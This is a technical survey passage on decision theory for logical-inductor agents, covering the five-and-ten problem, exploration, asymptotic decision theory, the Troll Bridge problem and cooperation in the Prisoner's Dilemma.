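Garrabrant's inductor resembles the standard algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. Every day this trader puts all its money into conditional contracts that keep the expected payoff of taking the 5 near $5 and of taking the 10 near $0. Its contracts on the 5 are accurate, so they lose nothing. Its contracts on the 10 are very inaccurate, but they are void because the agent takes the 5. The trader therefore has the same money the next day and can repeat the bets.

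Other traders can bet that taking the 10 pays $10, but they have too little money to move the price much, and they earn nothing from void contracts. No trader exploits these prices, so the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

The construction needs the deductive process to reveal each day's action and payoff by the following day, because until then the wealthy trader's money is at risk. If the process takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on days spaced further apart.

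Löb's theorem forces the naive proof-searching agent to take the 5, but nothing forces the mistake here. A different logical inductor might estimate the value of taking the 10 correctly, although the criterion does not guarantee that it will.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether the wealthy trader represents the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that researchers resort to such worst cases because the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones, though he called the question difficult. The commenter also suggested adding traders that would keep the price of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that this would not bankrupt the wealthy trader. That trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, and a high price on "the agent takes the 10" does not make the agent take it.

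### Exploration

The standard repair makes the agent take every action occasionally. Choose a small number ε, such as 0.01. Each day the agent does the following:

1. If the price of "I take the 5" is below ε, take the 5.
2. If the price of "I take the 10" is below ε, take the 10.
3. Otherwise, compare the two conditional expectations as before.

This agent can explore without a source of random numbers. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent would otherwise take the 5 every day. If the price of "the agent takes the 10" is below 1 cent, the agent takes the 10, and anyone who bought a share collects $1. If the price stays well above 1 cent, the agent keeps taking the 5, and anyone who sells shares makes money. The price therefore hovers around 1 cent, just as the price of the self-referential sentence χₙ hovers around 80 cents. The agent explores on about 1% of days, and no efficient trader can profit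 by predicting which days.

Exploration defeats the wealthy trader because its contracts on the 10 are now sometimes settled. The trader then loses 90 cents on each contract it sold for 10 cents, while the traders that bought those contracts gain. It must stop selling them or eventually run out of money. Garrabrant states that the agent converges to taking the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days. His more exact version is that the *lower density* of the days on which it takes the 5 is at most ε, which means that the running fraction of such days keeps returning to ε or below, or arbitrarily close to it.

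Exploration costs little in this problem, since taking the 5 on one day in a hundred loses an average of 5 cents a day. But a fixed chance of taking the worst action could ruin an agent that makes many decisions, some with a disastrous option. *What would I do* mentions that the agent can explore less and less often, so that the fraction of days it spends exploring tends to zero. The rate must not fall too fast. If the chance of exploring on day n is 1/n², the expected number of explorations over all time is only about 1.6, so the agent might learn almost nothing, whereas a chance of 1/n makes the expected number infinite. Exploring less often saves money in the five-and-ten problem, but it does not help if a single trial of some action would be fatal.

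Garrabrant considered another difficulty more serious. An exploring agent can take an action either because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration rule requires it. The two cases can differ in how long the agent runs and how predictable its action is. The agent mostly learns about a rejected action from days on which it explored, and the results may not show what would happen if it chose that action for its expected utility. This matters whenever something in the environment punishes exploration, as in the Troll Bridge problem, or when another player tries to predict the agent, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

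### A predictor with the same beliefs as the agent

Garrabrant's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor. The agent again takes a 5 or a 10, but it also receives up to $100 for being expected to take the 5. In dollars, its payoff on day n is

Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5).

(Garrabrant divides this by 1,000 to keep utilities between 0 and 1, which does not affect the choice.)

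| Price of "the agent takes the 5" | Payoff for taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 cents | $104 | $109 |
| 50 cents | $55 | $60 |
| 1 cent | $6 | $11 |

At any given price, taking the 10 pays $5 more than taking the 5. But if an agent takes the 5 on 99% of days, the price stays near 99 cents and the agent averages about $104 a day, compared with about $11 for an agent that takes the 10 on 99% of days.

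The exploring agent ends up with the $11. The day's prices are already fixed when it acts, and it can look them up. It can't tell from them whether it is about to explore, so the price of "the agent takes the 5" is about the same on exploration days as on other days. If the agent starts out taking the 5 almost every day, then on the rare days when it takes the 10 it gets $109 instead of $104. It learns that the 10 is better and starts taking it. The price of "the agent takes the 5" then falls, and the $100 reward shrinks with it. The agent's record never gives it a reason to switch back, because the 5 still pays $5 less than the 10 on any given day.

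The agent's estimates are correct here, so it has not accepted a spurious counterfactual. On each day, taking the 10 instead of the 5 adds $5 and leaves the price unchanged, which is why someone who favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would approve of its choice. The agent loses the larger reward because that reward depends on what it usually does, and varying one day's action does not reveal this.

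A much more powerful predictor removes the difficulty, since it can predict which days the agent will explore. An agent that explores by taking the 5 then gets $105, and one that explores by taking the 10 gets $10, so the agent learns to take the 5. LIDT can therefore do worse against a predictor no stronger than itself than against a much more powerful one. The earlier example of LIDT taking one box assumed a predictor equally accurate about both choices.

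The problem also arises outside logical induction. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience how much reward each action tends to bring, on problems like Newcomb's. They proved that such an agent can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows it. Always taking the 5 is not ratifiable in Garrabrant's example, because an agent known to do so could get $5 more by taking the 10.

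### Whether conditioning is at fault

Replying to Garrabrant, Slepnev observed that a modal agent, or an agent with a halting oracle, solves the original five-and-ten problem without a chicken rule. He inferred that the first failure comes from using a logical inductor as an approximation, not from what it approximates.

Eisenstat described a change to the inductor that supports this view. Suppose its prices always respect "and", "or" and "not", and it gives probability 1 to every sentence already proved. PA has a short proof of "if the agent takes the 10, it gets $10", so the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" is exactly 0, not just close to 0. If "the agent takes the 10" has a price of 0.10 cents, then "the agent takes the 10 and gets $10" has the same price, and the conditional price of getting $10 given taking the 10 is 1. The wealthy trader can no longer distort this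 conditional price, so the agent takes the 10 without exploring.

This works only when the agent can prove in time what each action leads to. Eisenstat noted that the example was meant to illustrate problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove this and must generalize from experience. In such a problem, "takes the 10 and gets nothing" may again have a small positive price, and the wealthy trader can use it. He thought more might carry over from modal UDT, but that the inductive problem was different in kind and would need new ideas.

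Part of modal UDT's advantage is that it errs toward overestimating actions it does not take. Its best-first search finds spurious proofs in favor of an untaken action before any against it. Testing the action then lets the agent correct the overestimate. An LIDT agent that underestimates an action avoids it, so the underestimate can last forever.

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) gives more evidence that conditioning itself can work. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of taking the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. LIDT applies that rule using a logical inductor's prices. Taylor replaced the inductor with an ideal oracle that correctly answers questions about conditional probabilities, including those of programs that consult the oracle.

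With an ordinary oracle of this kind, the agent can still be certain of taking the 5 and have a meaningless estimate for the 10. Taylor noticed that this state is extremely unstable. If the oracle's probabilities are accurate and the 10 has any positive probability, the estimate for the 10 is correct. She therefore required the oracle to be a limit of slightly inaccurate oracles that each give every possibility a positive probability. With each of these, the agent finds that the 10 is better and takes it, so it also takes the 10 in the limit. Game theorists use a similar device when they require an equilibrium to survive a small chance that players make mistakes.

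A comment on Taylor's post describes a case where her repair fails. Her agent chooses among three actions by making two choices in sequence. Suppose the first choice is between a payoff of 0 and continuing, and the second is between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The agent can settle on continuing and then taking 1/2, because in the slightly inaccurate oracles, taking 1 at the second stage can be correlated with a higher chance of having taken 0 at the first. This correlation makes 1 look worse than 1/2, even though the agent never takes 0 in the limit.

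The five-and-ten case therefore supports Slepnev's diagnosis, since accurate conditional probabilities lead the agent to the 10. The Newcomb-like case does not support it, because the agent's conditional expectations are already accurate there. A perfect oracle would also recommend the 10, because the prediction is a known constant and taking the 10 adds $5 to the payoff. Better estimates therefore cannot fix the problem. Proof-based agents can also lose money to a predictor of their own strength, as modal UDT based on PA does when the predictor searches for proofs in PA.

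### Training traders on the action taken

Another approach is to learn what follows from each action instead of conditioning on it. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* modifies the traders so that each receives a possible action as an extra input. For every action the agent could take, the traders place bets that would suit a world in which it takes that action, and the algorithm computes a separate set of prices. The agent uses each set to calculate the expected utility of the corresponding action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

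After the agent acts, the algorithm scores each trader only on the bets it made when given the actual action as input. As long as the agent takes the 5, a trader that predicts $5 for the 5 and $0 for the 10 has the same perfect record as one that predicts $5 and $10. Separate inputs avoid dividing by a tiny price, but the algorithm still gets no evidence about the action the agent doesn't take. Benson-Tilsen expected the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and offered it as a natural baseline.

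### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory tries to obtain that evidence without exploration. It uses functions called *embedders*. An embedder takes a strategy as input and returns the payoff of an agent with that strategy, so it gives a definite answer about strategies the agent does not use. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes, the agent has a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies, and it proceeds roughly as follows:

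1. Put its own program into each embedder and keep only those whose expected payoff matches what the agent really expects to get. This step is the *reality filter*.
2. For each remaining embedder, find the strategy with the highest expected payoff in it.
3. Choose the embedder that offers the highest payoff and follow its best strategy.

Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem with three embedders on its list.

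| Embedder | Payoff for the 5 | Payoff for the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $5 | $10 |
| Too pessimistic | $5 | $0 |
| Too optimistic | $20 | $10 |

The agent first chooses the optimistic embedder, takes the 5 and gets $5 instead of the predicted $20. That embedder eventually fails the reality filter. The pessimistic one still passes, but it predicts at most $5, so the agent chooses the accurate one, takes the 10 and gets $10. As in modal UDT's best-first search, the agent tests its overestimates but does not act on its underestimates.

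The theory's main success is on a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, which closely resembles Garrabrant's Newcomb-like case. The agent chooses between two actions. It receives $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability that a weak predictor assigns to its taking the first action, plus $1,000 if it takes the second. LIDT learns to take the second and gets about $1,000. The correct embedder replaces the agent with a strategy and uses the same strategy in the predictor's calculation, so always taking the first action pays $1,000,000 and always taking the second pays $1,000. If the agent learns to use this embedder, it takes the first action and gets the $1,000,000.

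The method has serious limits. It treats each choice separately, so it does not naturally handle multi-step plans. It also requires a finite list of embedders. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, but the list is infinite and contains, for every n, an embedder in which the button gives n shocks and then a reward on every later press. However many shocks the agent has received, the next press gives a reward in some remaining embedder, so the agent keeps pressing.

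The original paper's theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list also turned out to be false. Suppose the agent must make the same move as a copy of itself. Always choosing the same move succeeds, whichever move it is. But the original version of the agent divides its probability equally between strategies that look equally good, so it matches its copy only half the time. The agent falls even further short in an "evil" problem, where a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes the agent will not take, and one box is itself worth $10. Always taking the same box looks worth about $500 a round, whichever box it is, but the agent gets about $5.

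The theory's hardest test has been the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each goes straight or swerves. Going straight is best if the other driver swerves, but disastrous if both go straight. In *Where does ADT go wrong*, Demski argued that an agent using asymptotic decision theory crashes into its own copy. One embedder describes an opponent that knows the agent's strategy and responds to it, so "always go straight" makes the opponent swerve. This embedder passes the reality filter because it seems to describe the real game when given the agent's own program as input. Both drivers therefore go straight. Demski proposed checking each embedder against the strategy the agent finally chooses, though he suspected this might turn the theory into something like LIDT.

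The forum contributor Diffractor replied in the *Improved Writeup* that the imagined opponent and the real one use different lists of embedders. If the agents kept crashing, this embedder would still predict that the opponent swerves, so the reality filter would reject it. But in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), Diffractor accepted that that version of the theory still fails in chicken for a different reason. In one embedder, both drivers use the strategy under consideration, which favors swerving much of the time. In another, the opponent is a fixed copy of the agent, so going straight looks better whenever the copy is likely to swerve. Both embedders pass the filter, and the agent switches unpredictably between them and crashes on some days.

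Diffractor's repair adds a second filter. It takes the difference between an embedder's predicted payoff for a strategy and the agent's expected payoff conditional on choosing that strategy, then multiplies this difference by the probability of choosing it. A wealthy trader can still distort the conditional expectation for a strategy the agent almost never uses, but multiplying by such a small probability makes the distortion negligible. Diffractor proved that, with this repair, the agent's average shortfall relative to following the correct embedder tends to zero.

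The proof assumes that the correct embedder is on the finite list, that it passes both filters, and that the agent's expected payoffs match its real ones on average in the long run. The assumption about the filters is the hardest to satisfy. The agent must make its filters stricter over time to exclude wrong embedders, but if it does so too quickly, it also excludes the correct one. Diffractor could not show how quickly the correct embedder meets the stricter standard, and said this might happen uncomputably slowly.

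## The Troll Bridge problem

The chicken rule and exploration both make an agent take an action that it has not judged to be best, so that it does not misjudge the action forever. The Troll Bridge problem punishes an agent for acting on rules like these. It also tests whether an agent that reasons with probabilities avoids the circular arguments that Löb's theorem permits. There was some reason to expect that it would, because the Löbian obstacle, which keeps a proof-based agent from approving a successor like itself, does not apply to probabilistic agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this.

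### The bridge and the troll

An agent wants to get to the other side of a stream. It can cross a bridge or take a worse route through the water. A troll destroys the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) sets the payoffs:

- **+10** for crossing safely
- **0** for not using the bridge, called "staying" below
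- **−10** for crossing when the troll destroys the bridge

In the first version, the agent reasons in PA, and if it crosses the bridge, the troll destroys the bridge exactly when PA is inconsistent. Demski credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat. He thinks Tsvi Benson-Tilsen added the story, but he is not sure.

Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is a choice between a sure 5 and a risky action that pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. It has no troll. Modal UDT based on PA takes the 5, and Eisenstat showed that it also proves that the risky action pays 0.

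Eisenstat was answering Garrabrant's conjecture about what would follow from an untaken action. Roughly, the conjecture says that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would really have happened had A been true. In Eisenstat's example, PA proves that the risky action yields 0 and has no proof that it yields anything else, yet 0 is intuitively the wrong answer. Eisenstat also found a counterexample to a revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. *Counterfactual Induction* still builds a variant of logical induction on proof lengths, because proof lengths give definite answers about impossible situations.

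### Why a proof-based agent stays

Let the agent be modal UDT based on PA, and suppose it considers crossing before staying. It crosses if PA proves that crossing yields +10. Otherwise it checks whether staying provably yields +10, then whether crossing provably yields 0. If neither is provable, it stays, since staying provably yields 0. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be formalized in PA.

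1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays +10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows that PA proves every sentence beginning "if the agent crosses", including the one that promises +10. A proof of that sentence makes the agent cross, and PA can verify this, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
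5. Steps 3 and 4 make PA inconsistent. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Dropping the two assumptions of step 1 gives PA ⊢ □B → B.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ B.

If PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that crossing yields +10 or 0, because steps 3 and 4 would then produce a contradiction. The agent stays and gets 0.

The proof in *Troll Bridge* applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Armstrong objected that this is not valid in general. "A implies B" does not follow from "A implies (□B → B)". (If A is the sentence □B → B itself, the premise is trivial, but PA need not prove the conclusion.) The argument above avoids this problem by taking B to be the whole conditional. *Pitfalls with Proofs* retells the argument with a different error. It has the agent assume that its own logic is consistent, but a commenter pointed out that the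 agent cannot use that assumption in its proofs. The argument above does not need it.

The level-by-level method gives the same result. Let C mean that the agent crosses. A proof that crossing yields 0 would refute C, so the agent would already have passed its first check. The rule therefore simplifies to C ↔ □(C → ¬□⊥).

| Sentence | Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
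| The agent crosses | C ↔ □(C → ¬□⊥) | true | false | false | false |
| If it crosses, it gets −10 | C → □⊥ | true | true | true | true |
| If it crosses, it gets +10 | C → ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |

Both conditionals settle at true, since the agent does not cross. PA proves only the pessimistic one, because the agent crosses only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge.

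A stronger proof system helps only against a troll that checks the consistency of PA. An agent based on PA+1 crosses that troll's bridge, but it does not cross if the troll checks the consistency of PA+1 instead.

Limiting the proof search does not help either. Suppose the agent looks only for proofs of at most n symbols. Eisenstat notes that the length of the argument against crossing is proportional to log n, so the argument fits within the limit when n is large. No proof that crossing is safe can fit, since otherwise the agent would find it and cross. PA does prove "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", by tracing the agent's computation to show that it stays, but that proof is too long for the agent to find.

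### A defensible choice for a suspect reason

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot establish that the bridge is safe, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. Demski therefore accepts the agent's refusal to cross but objects to its reason. The agent is certain that the bridge would fall if it crossed, when one would expect it to be unsure. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, although its actions do not affect what PA proves.

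Eisenstat traces the error to a step that reasons backwards from an action to its cause. The agent crosses because its proof search succeeds, but the proof starts from the crossing and derives the search's success. This is valid logic but a strange way to work out the effects of an action. Causal reasoning cuts the links between an action and its causes, then considers what follows from the action alone. Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for logic.

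The case resembles the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory (EDT). A lesion inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An agent following EDT would not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it both makes the agent cross and brings down the bridge. Demski concludes that proof-based decision theory is close to EDT. In both, the agent evaluates an action as if it were an observation, by adding it to what the agent knows and seeing what follows.

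### The same refusal with probabilities

An agent with probabilities could treat the bridge as a gamble. If it were 99% sure that its logic was sound, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, far more than staying. Demski shows that an agent of the following kind still refuses. It gives probability 0 to everything PA refutes, and it acts by this rule:

- If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
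- If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The first two clauses are a version of the chicken rule and cover the cases where computing a conditional expectation would require dividing by 0. The troll now destroys the bridge if the first clause is the reason the agent crosses. Let B again be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

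1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. If crossing had a positive probability, its expected utility would be −10, because the agent gives probability 0 to crossing with any other result. Staying is worth 0, so the agent would have stayed.
3. The probability of crossing must therefore be 0. The agent crossed because of the first clause, and the troll destroyed the bridge.
4. So PA ⊢ □B → B, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ B.

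The agent expects −10 from crossing and stays. If PA is sound and the agent gives a positive probability to everything PA does not refute, the first clause never applies, just as the original chicken rule never does. The bridge is safe for an agent that crosses because it expects a better result from crossing, but this agent has proved that it will never cross for that reason. It gives crossing a positive probability only in the case where its own logic has failed.

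The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the agent loses only 0.000001 when the bridge falls. An ordinary gambler would cross if the chance of success were better than about one in ten million. This agent treats the loss as certain if it crosses, so it stays for a payoff of 0 and gives up a gain of 10. One could defend the proof-based agent by pointing out that it cannot weigh risks, but this agent can.

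Demski argues that the problem does not depend on the agent knowing every consequence of PA, only on the agent respecting the proofs it has found and eventually finding this one. A commenter objected that an agent with limited time might cross on a rough estimate before finding any proof. This objection is fair if □B means that some proof of B exists, because step 2 fails when the agent has not seen the proof. If □B means that the agent's own search finds a proof, step 2 holds, but the argument then requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Demski refers to Critch's theorem for this and adds that a limited search may not find the right proof.

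### Why exploration does not help

It seems that an agent could cross a few times, see that the bridge holds, and ignore the proof. An agent that always prefers staying needs something to make it cross, and exploration is the usual device. Demski argues that exploration is a dumb reason in the same sense as the chicken rule, because the agent crosses without having judged that crossing is a good idea. He connects the two through a series of small changes:

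1. Take an action if you prove that you will not take it.
2. Take an action if its probability is 0.
3. Take an action if its probability is below some small ε.
4. Take an action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules coincide for an agent that gives probability 0 to exactly the sentences PA refutes. The third extends the second to actions so rare that the agent's estimates of them are unreliable. The fourth serves the same purpose as the third but uses an outside source of randomness.

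For an agent that explores, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses in order to explore or if PA is inconsistent. The proof is almost the same as before. If PA proves that crossing yields −10, the agent crosses only when it explores or when its probabilities have broken down, and the bridge falls in both cases. Exploration also gives the agent misleading evidence, because the bridge falls every time it crosses to explore.

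Reinforcement learning agents that explore but do no logical reasoning can also fail here. An agent that starts out expecting the bridge to fall will cross only to explore, and each explosion will confirm its belief, while one that starts out optimistic will cross every day and do well. Demski does not count this as a true Troll Bridge problem, because the result depends on the agent's starting beliefs. A harsher troll could destroy the bridge unless the agent already had a record of safe crossings. Every such agent would then fail, but the failure would not reveal a mistake, because none could have done better. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) turns these points into two tests for a proper Troll Bridge problem: the agent must refuse to cross whatever it believed at the start, and it must seem that the agent could simply have crossed.

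Removing the chicken rule would protect the agent from the troll but expose it again to spurious proofs, which Demski considers a much more common problem. Modal UDT is vulnerable too, because its best-first search also leads it to take an action that PA proves it won't take.

### What logical inductors do

The results so far concern agents whose beliefs obey PA exactly, and the evidence is weaker for logical inductors. Demski first sketched an argument about logical inductors in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), with payoffs of 10 for a safe crossing, 5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. The agent chooses a policy using an early day's prices and also explores. If the deductive process has output a proof that crossing yields 0, the prices on late enough days should nearly agree with it. The agent then crosses only when it explores, and crossing does yield 0. By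 Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields 0. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail.

*Troll Bridge* makes a similar claim about LIDT with exploration. The agent may cross for a long time and reliably collect its +10, but it eventually finds the proof and never chooses to cross again. The post omits the argument for this case.

The step from a proof to a price is doubtful, because provability induction does not make a price jump when a proof appears. Replying to the 2017 sketch, Paul Christiano suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the wealth and trades to make the agent cross. If that trader could keep crossing attractive even after a proof against it, then "PA proves that crossing is bad" would no longer imply that the agent stays. Löb's theorem would then not apply, and the proof might never appear. Demski answered that the trader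 would be ruined at once in a market where prices jump to 1 on proof. He expected ordinary logical inductors to behave much the same, but he agreed that the difference between them and such a market might block the argument.

In 2018 a forum contributor followed up this exchange and found a loophole in the standard algorithm that favors Demski's side. The algorithm gives each trader a budget that limits its losses. Once the deductive process has released a sentence, every plausible assignment makes it true, so no trader can lose by buying it and the budget does not limit purchases. A trader with almost no money can wait for the proof and then order any number of shares it can write down, overwhelming the wealthy trader's bets. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore control the price and, through it, the agent, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires. This appears to let a standard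 inductor settle on refusing to cross, though nobody has written out a full proof.

The loophole also undermines Garrabrant's construction for the five-and-ten problem, in which a wealthy trader keeps the expected payoff of the 10 near zero. PA has a short proof that taking the 10 pays $10. Once that proof appears, a small trader can bet on the proved sentence without limit, and the agent takes the 10. Garrabrant's argument that different logical inductors can lead to different choices therefore fails as it stands, though its conclusion may still be true. The contributor strongly suspected that a suitable order of proofs could make any given inductor settle on either bill, and that the loophole might even give LIDT the same problem with spurious proofs as the naive proof-searching agent.

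Limiting the number of shares a trader can order in one day to its budget plus the worst-case value of its past trades closes the loophole, and the agent then probably crosses. A safe crossing has utility 1, staying has 0.5 and an explosion has 0. The designer adds a wealthy trader that buys conditional contracts on a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. While this trader has money, crossing looks better than staying, so the agent crosses except when exploration makes it stay.

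The trader's bets are profitable on average. If exploration brings down the bridge on 1% of crossings, a contract bought at 51 cents gains 49 cents on 99% of crossings and loses 51 cents on the rest, for an average gain of about 48 cents. Traders who push the price down lose money on average, so they should rarely grow rich enough to keep it down.

That "should" marks a step that has not been proved. Existing theorems cover gamblers who keep making unfavorable bets, but the argument needs a version in which such a gambler almost never overtakes a much richer opponent. It also assumes that news of explosions does not reach the market faster than news of safe crossings. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that places rapidly growing bets on proved sentences can exploit prices that approach 1 too slowly. According to the contributor, all the useful theorems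 about logical inductors still hold for the modified market.

Even if every step works, the designer has to know beforehand that crossing is good and install a rich trader that bets on it. The construction is evidence that a learning agent can keep crossing, but it gives no reason to think an agent would learn to do so without help.

### Accepting the agent's reasoning

Some readers see no mistake to correct. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* retold the proof in a way that sounds sensible: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is good, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge falls. Another observed that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion, but he thought the agent should ignore that inference when choosing and consider only what its action causes.

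Demski replies with the example of a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player then reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that poor players bungle long combinations, and that the plan would therefore fail. This reasoning treats the imagined move as evidence about the player's skill, when the player imagined it to find out whether it is good.

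Under questioning he conceded that a player who has independent reasons to think a move is typical of bad days may sensibly expect further mistakes after making it. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad because the later moves would be bad, and the later moves would be bad because this one looks bad. He allowed that the proof-based agent might be reasoning like the sensible player, since it cannot prove that the bridge is safe and would risk crossing only if something had gone wrong. The agent that uses probabilities has no such independent reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. Anyone who defends its reasoning has to accept that it should turn down 10 to avoid a possible loss of 0.000001, however confident it is in its logic.

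### Loosening the tie between proof and belief

An agent that does not fully believe what it has proved can cross, as in the modified market. Demski finds this unsatisfying because better beliefs then lead to worse decisions. Traders could profit by moving the prices closer to what PA proves, which is an improvement by the usual standards of logical induction, but this would stop the agent from crossing. No principle about belief explains why the agent should keep partly doubting this one proof.

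A commenter on *Troll Bridge* proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, or return to an earlier state of belief after finding it. Demski answered that the proof is short, while an agent's beliefs need time to become reasonable, so there may be no good moment to stop. An agent that wrongly judged a line of thought harmful would also have no way to discover the mistake. Returning to an earlier state does not fully restore the agent's ignorance, because the agent must remember enough to avoid repeating the reasoning, and it may infer from this what it was meant to forget.

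### Counterfactuals apart from conditional beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that the agent still respect logic but evaluate actions differently. The agent has a separate set of beliefs, not computed from its conditional probabilities, about what would happen if it took each action. The only fixed requirement is that these beliefs be right about the action the agent actually takes. If the agent believes it would get +10 by crossing and then crosses, it must get +10 or give up the belief.

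This blocks the argument at the step where a proof against crossing makes the agent stay. The argument supposes that PA proves crossing yields −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can remain at +10, so it may cross for a good reason and the troll may leave the bridge alone. PA can no longer derive □B → B, so Löb's theorem does not apply. With no proof against crossing, the conditional expectation can also be +10. The two expectations differ only in a hypothetical case that never arises.

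One could change the troll to punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski replies that this would punish every agent that does not decide as EDT does, and EDT does not cross either. Nobody could then cross safely, so staying would be correct.

When a commenter pressed him, Demski acknowledged that an agent that crosses despite a proof against crossing relies on a belief about its action that its own logic contradicts. He defends this on the grounds that an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has good evidence for its belief, and he would rather base counterfactuals on experience than on deduction.

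Freedom from logic also leaves too much room for error. By Demski's own argument, an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ in a real choice will accept bets that lose money overall. He therefore wants the two to converge as the agent learns, without any rule that makes them equal at every moment. Newcomb's problem shows why this is difficult. Suppose the first box holds $1 and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the second if it expects the agent to take only that one. Two hypotheses compete while the agent thinks it equally likely to take one box or both:

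| Hypothesis | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| The choice does not affect the contents | $5 | $6 |
| The contents match the choice | $10 | $1 |

The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the second hypothesis predicted. But a trader who backs the first hypothesis now bets that the second box was full all along, so taking both would have paid $11. No observation can refute this. Traders who bet that taking both would have paid $1 appear to lose their money permanently, and the agent can keep favoring both boxes.

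Conditional contracts would protect those traders, because a bet about taking both boxes is void when the agent takes one. But ordinary conditional contracts are built from shares whose prices respond to proofs, so the troll's argument applies again. Demski would need a contract that is void when its condition fails but whose price does not automatically follow a proof that the condition implies the result. Using such a contract would mean giving up the standard definition of conditional probability as a ratio, even where the ratio is well defined. He expects the agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but it could also cross because its contracts favored crossing, which might be enough to stop the proof. He had not constructed a market with such contracts when he published the proposal.

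## Cooperation and commitment between logical inductors

Two separately written FairBots cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and no opponent can exploit either of them. An LIDT agent that explores does not achieve this result against an opponent about as powerful as itself. It also learns to act against commitments it would have wanted to make. Researchers have since looked for ways to recover cooperation and commitment without going back to proofs.

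### Why an exploring agent learns to defect

Garrabrant considers an LIDT agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose the two play every day, and the agent starts out cooperating but defects on the 1% of days when it explores. The opponent cannot tell which days those are, so it cooperates about 99% of the time, whether or not the agent is exploring.

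| Chance that the opponent cooperates | Agent's expected payoff for cooperating | Agent's expected payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.98 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.02 |

As in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns from exploring that the tempting action always has a higher payoff. Here that action is defecting, and its payoff is higher by 1, so the agent begins to defect and never finds a reason to stop. The opponent learns that the agent defects and defects more and more often too, which lowers the agent's payoff from about 2 to about 1.

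FairBot does not explore, so a proof about its code shows what it will do every time. If it sometimes defected unpredictably, its opponent could not prove that it cooperates. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch stresses that such programs can do better than any correlated equilibrium of the ordinary game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. The only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which is the outcome the LIDT agent reaches.

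The comparison is a little unfair, because FairBot's programmers wrote its rule for this game, while LIDT is a general decision theory. Modal UDT, which is a closer match, cooperates with any program it can prove equivalent to itself. LIDT can also cooperate with an exact copy. The copy explores on the same days, so the two always act alike, and the agent learns that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. But a copy that explored on different days would break this pattern, so LIDT's cooperation is almost as fragile as CliqueBot's.

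### A bit that the predictor cannot see

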